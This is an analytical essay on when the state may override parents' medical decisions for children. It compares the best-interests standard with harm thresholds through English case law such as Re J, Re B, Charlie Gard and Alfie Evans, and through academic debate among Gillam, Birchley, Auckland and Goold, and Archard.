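Winters, in *When Parents Refuse*, argues that complicated and uncertain cases call for more concrete steps. In her three-part tool, staff identify what kind of disagreement they have, use checklists for the main elements of the harm principle and the zone, and then work through a "think list" of specific questions. Identifying the kind of disagreement could prevent a lot of argument about Holly. If her parents doubt that tubes work, the doctors can discuss the evidence, and if they are worried about lifting her, a hoist may resolve the disagreement. Neither evidence nor a hoist will help if they think pleasure matters more than growth.

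*Settling for second best* cites a review by McDougall and Notini that had already found nine frameworks in the field. In 2023, Salter and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion by recommending different principles for different purposes. As Salter explains, one principle determines who normally decides, others guide parents' and doctors' choices, and another determines when outsiders may intervene.

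Under this division, Holly's doctor should recommend whatever is medically best for her, and her parents may weigh that against the strain of caring for her. The doctor and parents can disagree without either failing in their role. Salter and colleagues also recommend that adults inform children and invite their views as far as their development allows. They wrote their recommendations for children from infancy to primary school, but a later essay on neonatal care concluded that these apply to newborns too.

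In *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* (2024), Diekema and his co-authors argue that much of the conflict between intervention principles is superficial. Different principles sometimes give the same guidance, and they often address different problems or assume different background conditions. Holly's case supports the first point. Diekema's threshold, Gillam's zone and Ross's basic needs would all support intervention if she were starving, and none of them would if she were thin but growing and happy. The principles could still give different guidance in the cases in between, such as a child whose growth slows a little each year.

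Some writers dispute that the question is nearly settled. Lantos (2018), in *Best Interest, Harm, God’s Will, Parental Discretion, or Utility*, concludes from an earlier round of essays that nobody had found a principle to resolve every case. Alderson (2017), in *Children’s consent and the zone of parental discretion*, rejects the zone more thoroughly. She objects that calling a choice "suboptimal" suggests that an optimal one exists, when many parents of very sick children see only dreadful options.

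Alderson's main complaint is that Gillam's team largely ignored children's own views, even in a case where a mother wanted cosmetic genital surgery for her 15-year-old. In her own research, Alderson met an eight-year-old who firmly chose agonizing leg-lengthening surgery and another girl of short stature who just as firmly refused treatment. Staff can't judge how much such an operation would harm a child without asking her. The 2023 recommendations partly address this complaint, and Salter suggests using play and drawing with children who can't easily explain themselves. Holly, for example, may not be able to discuss a feeding tube, but she can show whether she enjoys eating.

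### Should parents' reasons count?

Gillam holds that parents' reasons don't affect whether their decision is in the zone. Those reasons may matter in the second stage, because parents with a deep religious objection might react to being overruled in ways that hurt the child.

In 2025, Moore and Caruso Brown challenged this view by claiming that reasons can change which decisions are permissible. According to Bioethics Today, they also argued that reasons can reveal room for compromise, change how people estimate benefits and burdens, and expose the biases of both parents and doctors. Their article drew 17 commentaries. Several commentators objected that the claim about permissibility would make the decision depend on something other than the child's interests. Others warned that doctors would favor reasons that fit their own culture.

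Diekema would treat two equally starving girls alike, whatever their parents' reasons for refusing a feeding tube. But the reasons may help staff predict what happens next. Parents who want their daughter to stay light may also resist richer food, while parents who care about her enjoyment would probably welcome it. Staff can consider this under Gillam's second question without changing the limits of the zone. This gives Moore and Caruso Brown much of what they want, but it doesn't allow a good motive to excuse a harmful refusal on its own.

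### Do these tools change decisions?

There is little evidence on whether the zone of parental discretion works at the bedside. The University of Melbourne says that clinicians and teachers use it in Australia and abroad, and Gillam's team wrote in The Conversation that some clinical ethicists find it helpful. Neither source reports whether staff who used it made different decisions. Alderson complained in 2017 that the team had given no evidence of better decisions or better outcomes for families.

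Clinicians don't always seem to apply the threshold for involving the state that is accepted in the literature. In a Bioethics Today editorial, the ethics consultants Jenny Kingsley and Sabrina Derrington find that clinicians sometimes threaten to involve the state well below that threshold. In many of these cases the parents' choice is permissible, and the clinicians often don't know the parents' reasons for it.

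Doctors disagree enough for a good tool to make a difference. Wilkinson cites a survey in which 94 percent of Australian neonatologists would withhold resuscitation at 24 weeks if the parents asked. In studies from the United States and Britain, only 40 percent were comfortable doing so. Researchers could test Gillam's questions by sending the same patient files to many ethics committees and giving the questions to half of the committees. If the committees with the questions agreed with each other more often than the others did, the questions would have made decisions more consistent. Researchers would have to follow real families for years to find out whether children did better.

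## How does English law use a threshold of significant harm?

English law applies a harm threshold to social workers but not to hospitals. Before a court can place a child in the care of a local authority (the council responsible for child protection), the authority must prove that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. A hospital that disagrees with a child's parents about treatment only has to show that its plan is better for the child. The parents of two gravely ill children, Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans, argued that hospitals should have to prove harm too, but the courts rejected this.

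### Section 31, step by step

A local authority or the children's charity NSPCC can apply for a supervision order or a care order. Only a care order gives the local authority parental responsibility, which The Transparency Project says puts it "in the driving seat" for decisions about the child.

Under section 31(2) of the *Children Act 1989*, the court must be satisfied of the first two points below before it can consider the others.

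1. **Harm.** The child is suffering significant harm, or is likely to. Harm means ill-treatment, or damage to the child's health or development, including emotional and social development. Since 2005 it has included the effects of seeing or hearing someone else's ill-treatment.
2. **Poor care.** The harm is attributable to care below what it would be reasonable to expect a parent to give. (The alternative is that the child is beyond parental control.)
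3. **Welfare.** The child's welfare becomes the paramount consideration, and the judge decides whether an order would serve it.
4. **Proportionality.** The order must be a proportionate interference with the family's right to respect for family life, under article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

In the social worker's case of the underfed boy, the judge would compare the toddler's growth with what one could reasonably expect of a similar child. If he were thin because of an illness that his parents were doing their best to treat, the court could not make an order, because poor care hadn't caused the harm. But a mother who is too depressed to cook may fall below the standard of care without meaning him any harm.

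The prospect of a better foster home becomes relevant only at the third step. Even then, the judge would have to consider whether daily help at home could keep the child safe. Under section 31, the court therefore decides whether it may intervene before it decides what to do, and the second decision still depends on the child's welfare.

### Real possibilities and proved facts

Under section 31, harm is "likely" if there is a real possibility of it, whereas in ordinary speech the word means that something will probably happen. The worse the feared harm, the smaller that possibility can be, though judges don't put a number on it. A small chance that a father will shake his baby again may be enough, while the same chance that he will forget her lunch would not be.

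A judge must base a prediction of significant harm on facts that the local authority has proved are more likely than not to be true. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), usually called *Re J*, a local authority tried to rely on a suspicion. A mother known as JJ had lost her first child, T-J, in 2004 to injuries that were not accidental. A judge in an earlier case had found that either JJ or her partner at the time caused the injuries, and that the other had at least helped to hide the truth. JJ was now bringing up her daughter and two older children with a new partner. The authority argued that these three children were in danger because JJ might have injured T-J.

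All seven justices held that this possibility wasn't enough on its own. If a judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a mother injured her first baby, the judge can't make a care order for her next baby on that basis alone. Most people would see a real possibility of danger, but 50 percent falls just short of proof. At 51 percent, the judge treats it as a fact that she injured the first baby and can use that to predict more harm.

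A sharp line is awkward here because it could leave a child with a dangerous parent. The court accepted that risk because a lower standard would have let the state remove children on suspicion. It also thought such cases were very rare, since authorities can usually prove other facts. In *Re J* the authority could have relied on the cover-up, the failure to protect T-J and the decision to keep T-J away from health professionals, but it chose not to. As far as the court knew, JJ had since cared for the three children and a new baby without causing concern. The authority could still start again with better evidence.

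### A child removed at birth

Four months later, the same court considered how far the threshold applied when nobody had yet harmed the child. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (a child)* (2013), or *Re B*, concerned a girl, called Amelia in the judgments, whom a local authority had removed from her parents at birth.

Amelia's mother had spent years in an abusive relationship with her own stepfather. She had convictions for dishonesty and a history of false allegations. Psychiatrists had diagnosed her with somatisation disorder, in which a person repeatedly reports symptoms that have no adequate physical explanation, and factitious disorder, in which a person exaggerates or invents symptoms. Amelia's father had spent about 15 years in prison for robbery, burglary and violent crimes.

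Yet both parents visited Amelia often and treated her very well. The trial judge, Judge Cryan, found that they had shown their commitment to her "in spades". But he feared that, over a whole childhood, her mother might take her to doctors for treatment she didn't need, and that Amelia might grow up to copy her mother's behavior, or at least be confused by the difference between the real world and her mother's account of it. Professionals could reduce these risks by monitoring and supporting the family, but he thought the parents were too dishonest and manipulative to cooperate. He made a care order with a view to adoption.

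The Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision by four to one. All five justices agreed that the case crossed the threshold, though Lady Hale did so very reluctantly, according to UKSC Blog. The majority thought adoption was the only viable option, because the parents couldn't offer the basic cooperation that Amelia's safety would require. Lady Hale disagreed, saying that there was no risk of these parents abusing or neglecting their daughter, and that the case rested on a mere possibility of psychological harm. She thought nobody had shown that "nothing else would do", because no alternative to adoption had been tried.

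The justices also disagreed about the role of an appeal court. Three thought it should ask only whether the trial judge had been wrong about proportionality. Lady Hale and Lord Kerr thought it should decide proportionality for itself, while giving weight to the judge's advantage in having heard the witnesses. Lord Kerr still reached the same result as the majority.

UKSC Blog criticized the ruling because courts convict people only when they are sure of guilt, but can take a child away because of a "real possibility" of future harm. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a court that waited until it was sure of future harm could hardly protect anyone. Lady Hale's objection is stronger, because it doesn't dispute the threshold, only whether a fairly uncertain harm justified the most drastic remedy available. Amelia had never lived with her parents, so their good behavior on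 visits couldn't show how they would manage at home, but that was also a reason to try a supervised placement first.

*Re B* also shows that judges applying a harm threshold sometimes still have to make the long-term predictions that Mnookin distrusted. Judge Cryan had to predict a baby's emotional development from her parents' personalities. The cases Mnookin considered easy involved immediate danger, which section 31 doesn't require.

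### "Nothing else will do"

The phrase "nothing else will do" soon caused trouble. McFarlane (2016), a Court of Appeal judge, said in the speech *Nothing Else Will Do* that family lawyers, social workers and judges had got themselves into "a fair old spin over four short words". Taken literally, the phrase would make adoption nearly impossible, because a court can almost always try another month of support or another relative.

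Child Protection Resource's *And what do we mean by ‘nothing else will do’?* traces how judges tried to limit the effect of that phrase. Some people thought that a 2013 decision, *Re B-S*, had made adoption orders harder to get, but the country's senior family judge explained in 2014 that he hadn't meant to change the law. In 2016, *Re W* established that the phrase is the wrong test for choosing between two suitable placements. In a judgment quoted by the blog Suesspicious Minds, the Court of Appeal said that the phrase only described proportionality, and that the justices had qualified it by referring to "the overriding requirements pertaining to the child's best interests". On this reading, a judge may approve adoption if no other realistic plan would meet the child's needs. Local Government Lawyer's *Judge criticises regular misunderstanding of Lady Hale’s “nothing else will do” adoption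 comment* (2024) reports a family judge's complaint that people were still regularly misapplying the phrase.

### Ashya King

Hospitals can bring disputes to court without using section 31. They can apply for an order about a specific issue under section 8 of the Children Act, or rely on the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, an old power to protect children that doesn't come from statute. Either way, the judge decides according to the child's best interests. Unlike a hospital, a local authority that wants to use the inherent jurisdiction must first show, under section 100, reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm.

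The attempt to change this began with a sentence in the case of Ashya King, a boy with a brain tumor. In 2014, after surgeons had removed the tumor, his parents took him out of hospital without telling his doctors because they wanted a different follow-up treatment. He needed treatment urgently and was being fed through a tube. The family went to Spain, where police arrested the parents. By the time Mr Justice Baker heard the case, the parents had found proton therapy in Prague and the money to pay for it, and nobody opposed the plan. He approved it and wrote that the state had "no business interfering" with parents' decisions unless their unreasonable care was causing the child significant harm or was likely to.

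Bridgeman, in *A threshold of significant harm (f)or a viable alternative therapeutic option?*, calls this a tenuous basis for a new legal test. Baker listed Ashya's welfare as the first principle he had to apply, and he never considered whether the parents' plan would cause significant harm. Since everyone agreed, he had no dispute to resolve by applying a harm threshold.

### Charlie Gard

Charlie Gard had a rare inherited disease that deprived his cells of energy. He couldn't breathe unaided or move his arms and legs, and he was deaf and severely brain damaged. His parents accepted that his life as it was wasn't worth sustaining, but they hoped that nucleoside therapy, an experimental treatment in the United States, would improve it. Auckland and Goold (2018), in *Defining the limits of parental authority*, report that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had been willing to try the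 therapy until Charlie had a series of seizures. His doctors then concluded that the brain damage made any treatment futile.

In April 2017, in *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates and Others*, Mr Justice Francis allowed the hospital to withdraw all treatment except palliative care. Nobody had treated Charlie's form of the disease with nucleoside therapy, although it had helped patients with another form somewhat. The American specialist who offered it thought there was a theoretical possibility that it would work, but he had not yet examined Charlie.

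On appeal, the parents' lawyers accepted that parents can't force a doctor to treat their child. If every doctor refuses, a court may as well break the deadlock by asking what is best for the child. But here another doctor was willing to treat the child, so the lawyers argued that there was no deadlock and that a court could stop the parents only if their plan risked significant harm. Without that limit, they argued, a judge could replace any parent's decision with one he preferred.

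The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Yates v Great Ormond Street* (2017). Lord Justice McFarlane, who gave the main judgment, explained that Baker's sentence concerned the police and the local authority, who had intervened when Ashya disappeared from hospital. It did not concern the choice of treatment. A long line of cases had established that no other "factor or filter" came before best interests. In 1991, for example, judges had refused to make intolerable suffering the test for withholding life support. In *Re T* (1997) they had refused to ask whether parents were being reasonable in rejecting a liver transplant for their child. (The parents in *Re T* won all the same, so the best-interests standard doesn't always favor the doctors.)

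He also accepted two practical arguments from the hospital's barrister, Katie Gollop. One was that a harm test would bring more cases to court, because parents would try to show that inferior treatments did no significant harm. The other concerned professional guidance that lets doctors consider stopping life support when a child is too ill to benefit from continued life. *How should we decide how to treat the child* (Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023) explains that a harm test could exclude such children, because a child can be beyond benefit without being in pain.

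McFarlane then said that the parents would have lost under their own test. Francis had found that the therapy would not help Charlie and would only prolong an "awful existence", so McFarlane was confident that Francis would also have found significant harm if asked to consider it.

This was a shortcut because, as Bridgeman points out, the High Court had heard no argument about significant harm, and the Court of Appeal heard little about how such a test would apply to a dying child on a ventilator. She also notes that the burdens of ventilation don't change much over time, while its benefits do. Ventilation may be worth enduring while a treatment might work, and pointless once that chance has gone. If ventilation is harmful because it lacks benefit, a judge has to weigh its benefits against its burdens to find the harm, which the best-interests standard already requires.

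In June the Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal. Lady Hale said that parents may not insist on treatment "by anyone" if it isn't in their child's best interests. The European Court of Human Rights did not overturn the decision. In July the parents returned to the High Court with support from a panel of international experts, two of whom had examined Charlie. But a new scan showed that his muscles had wasted irreversibly, and his parents accepted that it was too late.

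### Alfie Evans

In *E (A Child) Re* (2018), Lady Justice King gave the Court of Appeal's judgment on Alfie Evans, who was 21 months old. He had catastrophic brain damage and depended on a ventilator at Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool. His parents wanted to fly him to a hospital in Rome, and perhaps later to one in Munich. Surgeons there would make openings for breathing and feeding tubes, so that he might eventually live with them. If he showed no prospect of improving after about six months, his parents would accept the withdrawal of life support.

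Mr Justice Hayden found that this plan would achieve nothing and wasn't in Alfie's best interests. Alfie's parents didn't challenge that finding in the Supreme Court, but argued that the judge had applied the wrong test. They asked why the state must prove significant harm before it takes a child from his parents, perhaps for only a few months, but not before he is separated from them forever by death.

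The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of Alfie Evans* (2018) gives three justices' reasons for refusing to hear the appeal. They called best interests the "gold standard" for decisions about children and section 31 a special exception. Many children might do better in other families, and Parliament wanted to prevent "social engineering", so it required the state to prove harm before comparing homes. The justices thought treatment disputes were different because doctors may not lawfully give a child treatment that isn't in his interests. If the court let Alfie's ventilation continue merely because it did him no significant harm, it would be authorizing treatment that the law forbids.

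The point about social engineering is persuasive. Alder Hey wasn't comparing Alfie's parents with richer or better-educated ones, and a ruling about his ventilator gave nobody a general power over his upbringing. The argument from the doctors' duty is weaker. Everyone agreed that doctors must act in a child's interests, but the argument also assumes part of what the parents disputed, which was who should judge those interests when another hospital was willing to help. Mr Justice Francis had observed in Charlie's case that most people would consider a National Health Service hospital trust to be as much an arm of the state as a local authority.

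The choice of test may also have mattered more for Alfie than for Charlie. Hayden had made no finding of significant harm, because nobody had asked him for one, and the justices acknowledged that Alfie probably couldn't feel pain, though it was possible that he could. At Gillam's hospital in Melbourne, staff kept a similar child on a ventilator because they couldn't say that it was hurting the child. An English court applying the same harm threshold might have let Alfie go to Rome.

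### Should hospitals have to prove harm?

Auckland and Goold, writing about Charlie's case in 2018, shared the parents' worry that courts had too much power, but thought the judges had been right to reject the proposed harm test. Judges would have had to argue about what counts as harm and how much of it is significant, without the framework they had developed over decades for best interests. A harm test might even have challenged parents more directly, because a judge would have to decide whether their choice was bad enough to override, rather than weigh their views among many other things.

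A year later, Auckland and Goold had come to support a threshold. Their *Parental Rights, Best Interests and Significant Harms* (2019) proposes that parents should choose among the available medical options unless their decision carries a "serious risk of significant harm". If it does, the court should choose whatever is best for the child. As in section 31, the court would consider harm first and the child's best interests second, but it would assess the parents' decision and wouldn't have to find that they had fallen below a reasonable standard of care. This matters because parents who accept a respected specialist's offer of treatment are hardly behaving unreasonably, so a court that applied the whole of section 31 might be unable to stop them even if the treatment were agonizing.

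According to Archard and colleagues, Auckland and Goold's reasons include respect for different values, parents' wish to pass on their own values, and the privacy of family decisions. Auckland and Goold also cite the worldwide attention these cases attracted as evidence of a gap between the law and what many people think it should be.

Bridgeman answers that the courts should have concentrated on evidence. A judge can choose what is best for a child only if there are real options, and in April 2017 Charlie's parents couldn't show that nucleoside therapy was one. She thinks they might well have been able to if they had gathered their panel of experts three months earlier. The judge could still have ruled against them, because a medically possible treatment can be too burdensome. Her advice is useful to parents in disputes about whether a treatment works, but less useful to a family like Alfie's,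 who mainly disagreed with the doctors about whether more months on a ventilator were worth having.

She also objects that a harm test suggests bad parenting, because "significant harm" is the language of child protection. Suggesting this in public about parents who have spent months at a hospital bedside would be harsh, and it could destroy any remaining trust between them and the staff.

#### The case for keeping best interests

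The philosopher Archard, the lawyer Cave and the children's intensive care doctor Brierley go further and challenge the deference to parents that lies behind the threshold. If parents and doctors prefer different treatments and agree that neither is significantly harmful, a harm test alone can't determine which the child should have. The parents' choice prevails only if the law also presumes that parents should decide. That presumption needs its own defense, because one could equally well presume in favor of the doctors.

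The usual defense is that parents know and love their child best. Archard and colleagues reply that knowing a child isn't the same as knowing what is good for her. A mother may know that her child hates needles and calms down when someone sings, without knowing whether a drug will help. Love can also distort judgment, especially when it comes with hope. Reasonable disagreement about values doesn't show that parents should prevail either, since the doctors' view is also reasonable. Some disagreements are about facts, such as a diagnosis, and medical expertise should count for more on those.

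These arguments work well against a right to decide for one's child, but less well against a default rule that parents decide. Somebody has to consent to a child's routine treatment, and English law already gives that job to parents. Archard and colleagues accept that it may be better for the law to presume that parents choose well, even though some don't. But they object to keeping that presumption once the parents' choice is proved to be worse for the child.

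They also deny that consistency requires the same test in both kinds of case. A care order can bring long-term monitoring, and parents may lose their child permanently. In a typical treatment dispute, as in Charlie's and Alfie's cases, the parents have brought their child to the doctors and asked for help. But the fact that they sought help could equally support *more* protection for such parents, since they have given the state less reason to distrust them.

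Archard and colleagues' most original argument is that a harm threshold might let parents choose treatments that a doctor couldn't lawfully give. Surgery would be a crime without a legal exception for "proper medical treatment", and consent alone doesn't make it lawful. In *R v BM* (2018), a court held that a body modifier had acted unlawfully when he removed a customer's ear and split another's tongue, although the customers had agreed. Archard and colleagues think that treatment against a child's interests may also fall outside the exception.

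They concede that the courts have barely defined "proper medical treatment", and that the problem doesn't arise when parents refuse a treatment. The argument also depends on the doctor believing that the treatment is wrong for the child, but the American specialist believed that nucleoside therapy might help Charlie. The argument is therefore a good reason not to make Great Ormond Street's doctors give a treatment they oppose, which English law doesn't do anyway. It is a weaker reason to stop someone else from giving it.

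Nobody knows how much a new test would change. The barrister Victoria Butler-Cole, whom Archard and colleagues quote, expects very little change, because doctors rarely go to court unless they feel strongly that the parents' plan would breach their duty to the child. She thinks judges would stretch the idea of harm to cover children who can't feel pain. Giles Birchley, who has studied how clinicians make these decisions, thinks the effects could be minimal or radical.

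### Attempts to change the statute

Both families' cases led to campaigns for new laws, known as Charlie's Law and Alfie's Law. In 2021 the MP Bambos Charalambous introduced the Children (Access to Treatment) Bill as part of the effort to enact Charlie's Law, but the bill failed. Baroness Finlay, a member of the House of Lords, then proposed an amendment to the Health and Care Bill. It would have barred courts from stopping parents who sought "disease-modifying treatment", in Britain or abroad. Courts could have intervened only if the medical institution wasn't generally regarded as responsible and reliable, or if the plan posed a disproportionate risk of significant harm.

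Charlie's parents could have relied on this clause, though they would still have had to overcome McFarlane's view that the therapy would harm him. Alfie's parents might not have been able to use it, because breathing and feeding tubes don't modify a disease.

Parliament rejected the amendment but agreed, in section 177 of the Health and Care Act 2022, to a review of why such disputes arise. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics carried out the review, and in its 2023 report it briefly considered a harm threshold and found no compelling reason to adopt one. In August 2023, legal aid became available to parents when a hospital applies to withdraw their child's life-sustaining treatment.

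Every proposal for a harm threshold in medical cases had therefore failed by the end of 2023. It is uncertain whether anyone in Parliament has revived the idea since then, or whether a proposal is pending in late 2026.

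## Is "serious harm" any less indeterminate than "best interests"?

Supporters of a harm threshold often say that doctors, parents and judges recognize harm more easily than they recognize a child's best interests. Birchley (2016), in *Harm is all you need?*, replied that this is true only in cases nobody disputes. Almost everyone agrees that a parent who hits a child on the head with a saucepan is harming her. But if a father wants doctors to take his dying son off a ventilator, people who know all the medical facts can still disagree about whether this would be a catastrophe or no harm at all.

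People disagree about what counts as serious harm because any idea of harm depends on an idea of what is good for the child. As Archard and colleagues point out, Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, so a judge can't identify harm without deciding what interests a child has and how much each matters. In *The harm threshold and parents' obligation to benefit their children*, Birchley (2016) added that competent adults disagree about whether dying, being in pain or living with a disability are harms. He conceded that if everyone used the same ranked list of harms and interests, the two tests would give different answers, because the harm threshold aims to avoid harm and the best interests test aims to do the most good. Without such a list, he thought, both tests depend on the values of whoever applies them.

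### Four babies from African clinics

Birchley's main evidence comes from how English courts use section 31, the threshold for care orders. He compared four cases decided between 2004 and 2014. In each, a childless couple of African origin living in Britain went to a clinic in Africa after conventional fertility treatment failed. Many of the women had phantom pregnancies. They went through what they believed was labor, and the clinics gave them babies who turned out to be unrelated to them. The women were convinced the babies were theirs, and the couples looked after them extremely well.

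The authorities removed the babies when the couples returned to Britain. In *Haringey Local Authority v C* (2004), the judge accepted that somebody had cruelly deceived the woman, but he still removed the child permanently. He feared that the boy would grow up believing that his birth was a miracle, that the truth might devastate him, and that he would have no family medical history. In two of the later cases, the media reported that the couple could keep the baby. In one of these, in 2014, the judge found that the child had suffered harm, but not from the couple.

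The contrast between the 2004 and 2014 rulings is weaker evidence about harm than Birchley suggests. Section 31 also requires the harm to come from poor care, and the two judges seem to have disagreed mainly about that. A court may also leave a child where he is after finding the threshold crossed, so a couple's keeping a baby doesn't show that the judge found no harm. The 2004 ruling supports Birchley better on its own, because the judge was predicting how a well-loved boy would one day react to his origins, which is the kind of forecast Mnookin thought courts couldn't make. Birchley's simpler example is that English judges have ruled both ways on whether a child's cultural background can affect how serious a harm is.

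### Does a finding of harm blame the parents?

Birchley's other objection is that "harm" sounds like an accusation. In recent English cases about parents who refused blood for religious reasons, judges avoided the word, perhaps because they sympathized with the parents. If judges are reluctant to say that loving parents are harming their child, a harm threshold may fail to protect that child. He allowed that judges may have avoided the word simply because the law doesn't require them to find harm in those cases. Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, thought Birchley had given little evidence for the claim. Parents probably resent being overruled whatever word the judge uses, and may prefer a test under which it happens less often.

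Later research supports Birchley about English law but suggests a different cause for the blaming of parents. In *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Neefjes (2023) found eight English cases in which courts decided on medical treatment under section 31. To show poor care, local authorities cited missed appointments, "inappropriate" behavior towards staff, and the parents' mental health, personal histories and relationships. Dutch and German courts also apply a harm threshold to medical decisions, but their laws don't compare parents with a reasonable parent. The blame may therefore come mostly from the English test of care. A hospital that had to prove only the danger to the child would have less reason to collect evidence of the parents' failings.

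### Defending the threshold on moral grounds

McDougall (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the normative basis of the harm threshold*, accepted that harm to a child is indeterminate but denied that this defeats the threshold. Supporters of the threshold can rely on moral arguments instead, above all that parents have a valid claim to make decisions for their children as long as those decisions aren't harmful. Similarly, juries disagree about what counts as a reasonable doubt, but this doesn't prove that courts should convict people on weaker evidence.

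Wilkinson (2019), in *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making*, also defends the threshold without claiming that it is clearer. He argues that reasonable people weigh the benefits and burdens of treatment differently, that raising a child requires making ethical choices for her, and that the state tolerates second-best choices everywhere else. Doctors often go along with a useless but harmless complementary medicine because parents want it. As a compromise, he proposes applying the threshold only when parents want a treatment that other health professionals are willing to provide.

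Birchley answered McDougall that a moral standard is of little use if it doesn't do in practice what it should do in theory. He also questioned the moral claim. On many accounts, parents have authority over their children because they have a duty to do them good. People reasonably disagree about the value of French lessons or lacrosse, but he thought health was a more basic good. Nearly everyone needs it to flourish, and doctors know a great deal about it. He therefore thought parents should normally agree to treatment that benefits their child.

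This dispute has less effect on practice than one might expect. In *Harm isn't all you need* (2016), Wilkinson and Tara Nair drew on a case from Wilkinson's own work, in which parents refused a vitamin K injection for their newborn. By Birchley's account, they exposed the baby to a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophic harm. Wilkinson didn't go to court, out of respect for the parents' discretion. Birchley agreed with the decision but thought the best reason for it was to keep the family's trust, so that doctors could help if the baby faced a greater danger. (The baby did later need antibiotics.)

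The vitamin K case also shows that "significant risk of serious harm" is unclear about how to combine the severity of a harm with its probability. The possible harm was extremely severe but very unlikely. Nobody wanted to use force at a risk of 1 in 10,000, but Wilkinson and Birchley might well have disagreed if the risk had been 1 in 100.

### A line at 20

A numerical example shows how a threshold can and can't help with uncertainty. Suppose assessors rate how well a child would fare under each option from 0 to 100, and any rating may be up to 10 points too high or too low. Under the harm threshold, outsiders may overrule the parents' choice only if it is worth less than 20.

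The best-interests standard requires assessors to rank the options. If their rating of each option can be off by up to 10 points, they can get the order of two options wrong whenever the true values are less than 20 points apart. Under the harm threshold, they only compare the parents' choice with a fixed value, here 20 points, so they can make a mistake only if that choice is truly worth between 10 and 30 points.

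| True value of parents' choice | True value of doctors' choice | Best-interests standard | Harm threshold at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75 | Disputable | Leave it to the parents |
| 45 | 75 | Overrule the parents | Leave it to the parents |
| 25 | 75 | Overrule the parents | Disputable |
| 25 | 35 | Disputable | Disputable |
| 5 | 75 | Overrule the parents | Overrule the parents |

The harm threshold works best when the options are worth 70 and 75. Nobody can reliably say which is better, but even the most pessimistic assessor would rate the parents' choice at 60, far above the threshold. But assessors could rate a parental choice worth 25 anywhere from 15 to 35, on either side of the threshold, so it is as disputable as any best-interests case.

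If the doctors' choice is worth 75 and the parents' is worth 25, everyone can see which is better, so there is no dispute under the best-interests standard. The harm threshold creates one, because people can still disagree about whether the parents' choice is bad enough to justify force. The same problem arises when parents refuse surgery for a cleft lip.

Saunders argued that harm can't be more indeterminate than best interests, because anyone assessing best interests has to consider benefits as well as harms, and people disagree about both. He is right that a full account of a good life is harder to agree on than an account of harm. But a judge can compare two options without a full account if one option is obviously better. Archard and colleagues add that "best" has a natural end point, whereas somebody has to decide where harm becomes "significant". If assessors in the example also disagree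 about whether the line belongs at 15 or 25, they can dispute any parental choice worth between 5 and 35.

How much the threshold helps therefore depends on where real cases fall. If the two options' values were spread evenly and independently across the scale, assessors could misrank 36 percent of pairs, while only 20 percent of parents' choices would fall between 10 and 30. The threshold would then reduce disputes by almost half. If instead hospitals argued only with parents whose choices were spread evenly between 10 and 40, and the doctors' choice was always worth 75, nobody would dispute which option was better, but two-thirds of cases would be disputable under the threshold.

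### Harm compared with what?

The ratings measure how well a child would be doing overall. In ordinary speech, harm usually means being worse off than before, or than one would otherwise have been, and Saunders shows that this comparison can give odd results. Suppose a family moves for a parent's job, and their daughter loses her friends and changes schools. If her life falls from 90 to 65 on the scale, she has arguably suffered significant harm, but few people would want a court to stop the move. A boy whose neglectful parents leave him at 15 year after year is no worse off than before, yet he clearly needs help.

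If harm is defined as whatever justifies intervention, then, as Saunders points out, a judge can't use harm to explain why she is intervening. Saunders would rather ask whether the parents' decision is good enough for the child, and the line at 20 is really a line between decisions that are good enough and those that aren't.

Saunders doesn't claim that his line is any less indeterminate. He also leaves open whether "good enough" is the same for every child or depends on the best option available to her. That matters for a gravely ill girl whose options are all worth less than 20, because under a fixed line nothing her parents chose would be good enough.

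The example also assumes that any two assessors are at most 20 points apart. When parents believe that a treatment endangers their child's soul, the gap can cover the whole scale. The doctor of the girl who needs a transfusion rates refusing it near 0, while her parents, who are Jehovah's Witnesses, rate *accepting* it near 0, and no medical evidence will narrow the gap. The choice of test makes no difference here, because a judge who calls the girl's death a serious harm and a judge who says that living is in her best interests both make the assumption that Brummett pointed out, that receiving blood won't deprive her of salvation.

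### Where real cases fall

Neefjes compared reported cases from 1990 to 2022 in which English, Dutch or German courts considered parents' refusal of treatment. Courts authorized treatment in 30 of the 32 cases where it was meant to save the child's life, and in 12 of the 14 where the child's life wasn't at stake. Most of these parents' choices were probably so far below the line in the example that both tests gave the same answer. Neefjes concluded that a harm threshold would change few English outcomes and hardly reduce the number of court cases.

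Parents did slightly better under a harm threshold, winning three of just over 20 Dutch and German cases compared with one of 25 English ones, but these numbers are too small to show much. In one German case that parents won, a deaf couple had refused a cochlear implant, an electronic hearing device, for their youngest child. The court weighed the child's deafness against the many hours the child would have to spend away from home learning to speak, and left the decision to the parents. German judges may consider a child's physical, mental and spiritual well-being, whereas Dutch judges may consider only health, and Neefjes thinks a Dutch court might well have ordered the implant. A legislature can thus make harm more definite by specifying which interests count, but in doing so it makes the value judgment itself.

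The threshold would probably matter most for children who can no longer suffer. Wilkinson puts prolonged life support for an unconscious child in several categories at once, including treatment that may be harmful and treatment that certainly does significant harm. In 2021, lawyers for the mother of Pippa Knight, a girl in a persistent vegetative state, argued in an English court that treatment couldn't harm a child who couldn't suffer. The judge decided that the daily medical procedures were still burdens on her. Under a harm threshold, lawyers would have the same argument over whether those burdens were significant harm.

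#### What happens before anyone goes to court

Court records leave out the many disagreements that hospitals settle themselves. For *'Best interests' in paediatric intensive care* (2017), Birchley, Gooberman-Hill and colleagues interviewed 14 parents, 10 doctors, 8 nurses and 7 ethics committee members at three English intensive care units. The parents said decisions should be about the child alone, while some clinicians openly considered the family's interests too. When parents didn't want to stop treatment, clinicians tried to persuade them, and if that failed, they often waited until the parents could see for themselves that the child was deteriorating. The clinicians avoided the courts, which they considered slow, divisive and inconsistent. One father said his consultant was good at making things seem like a choice, "even if it isn't".

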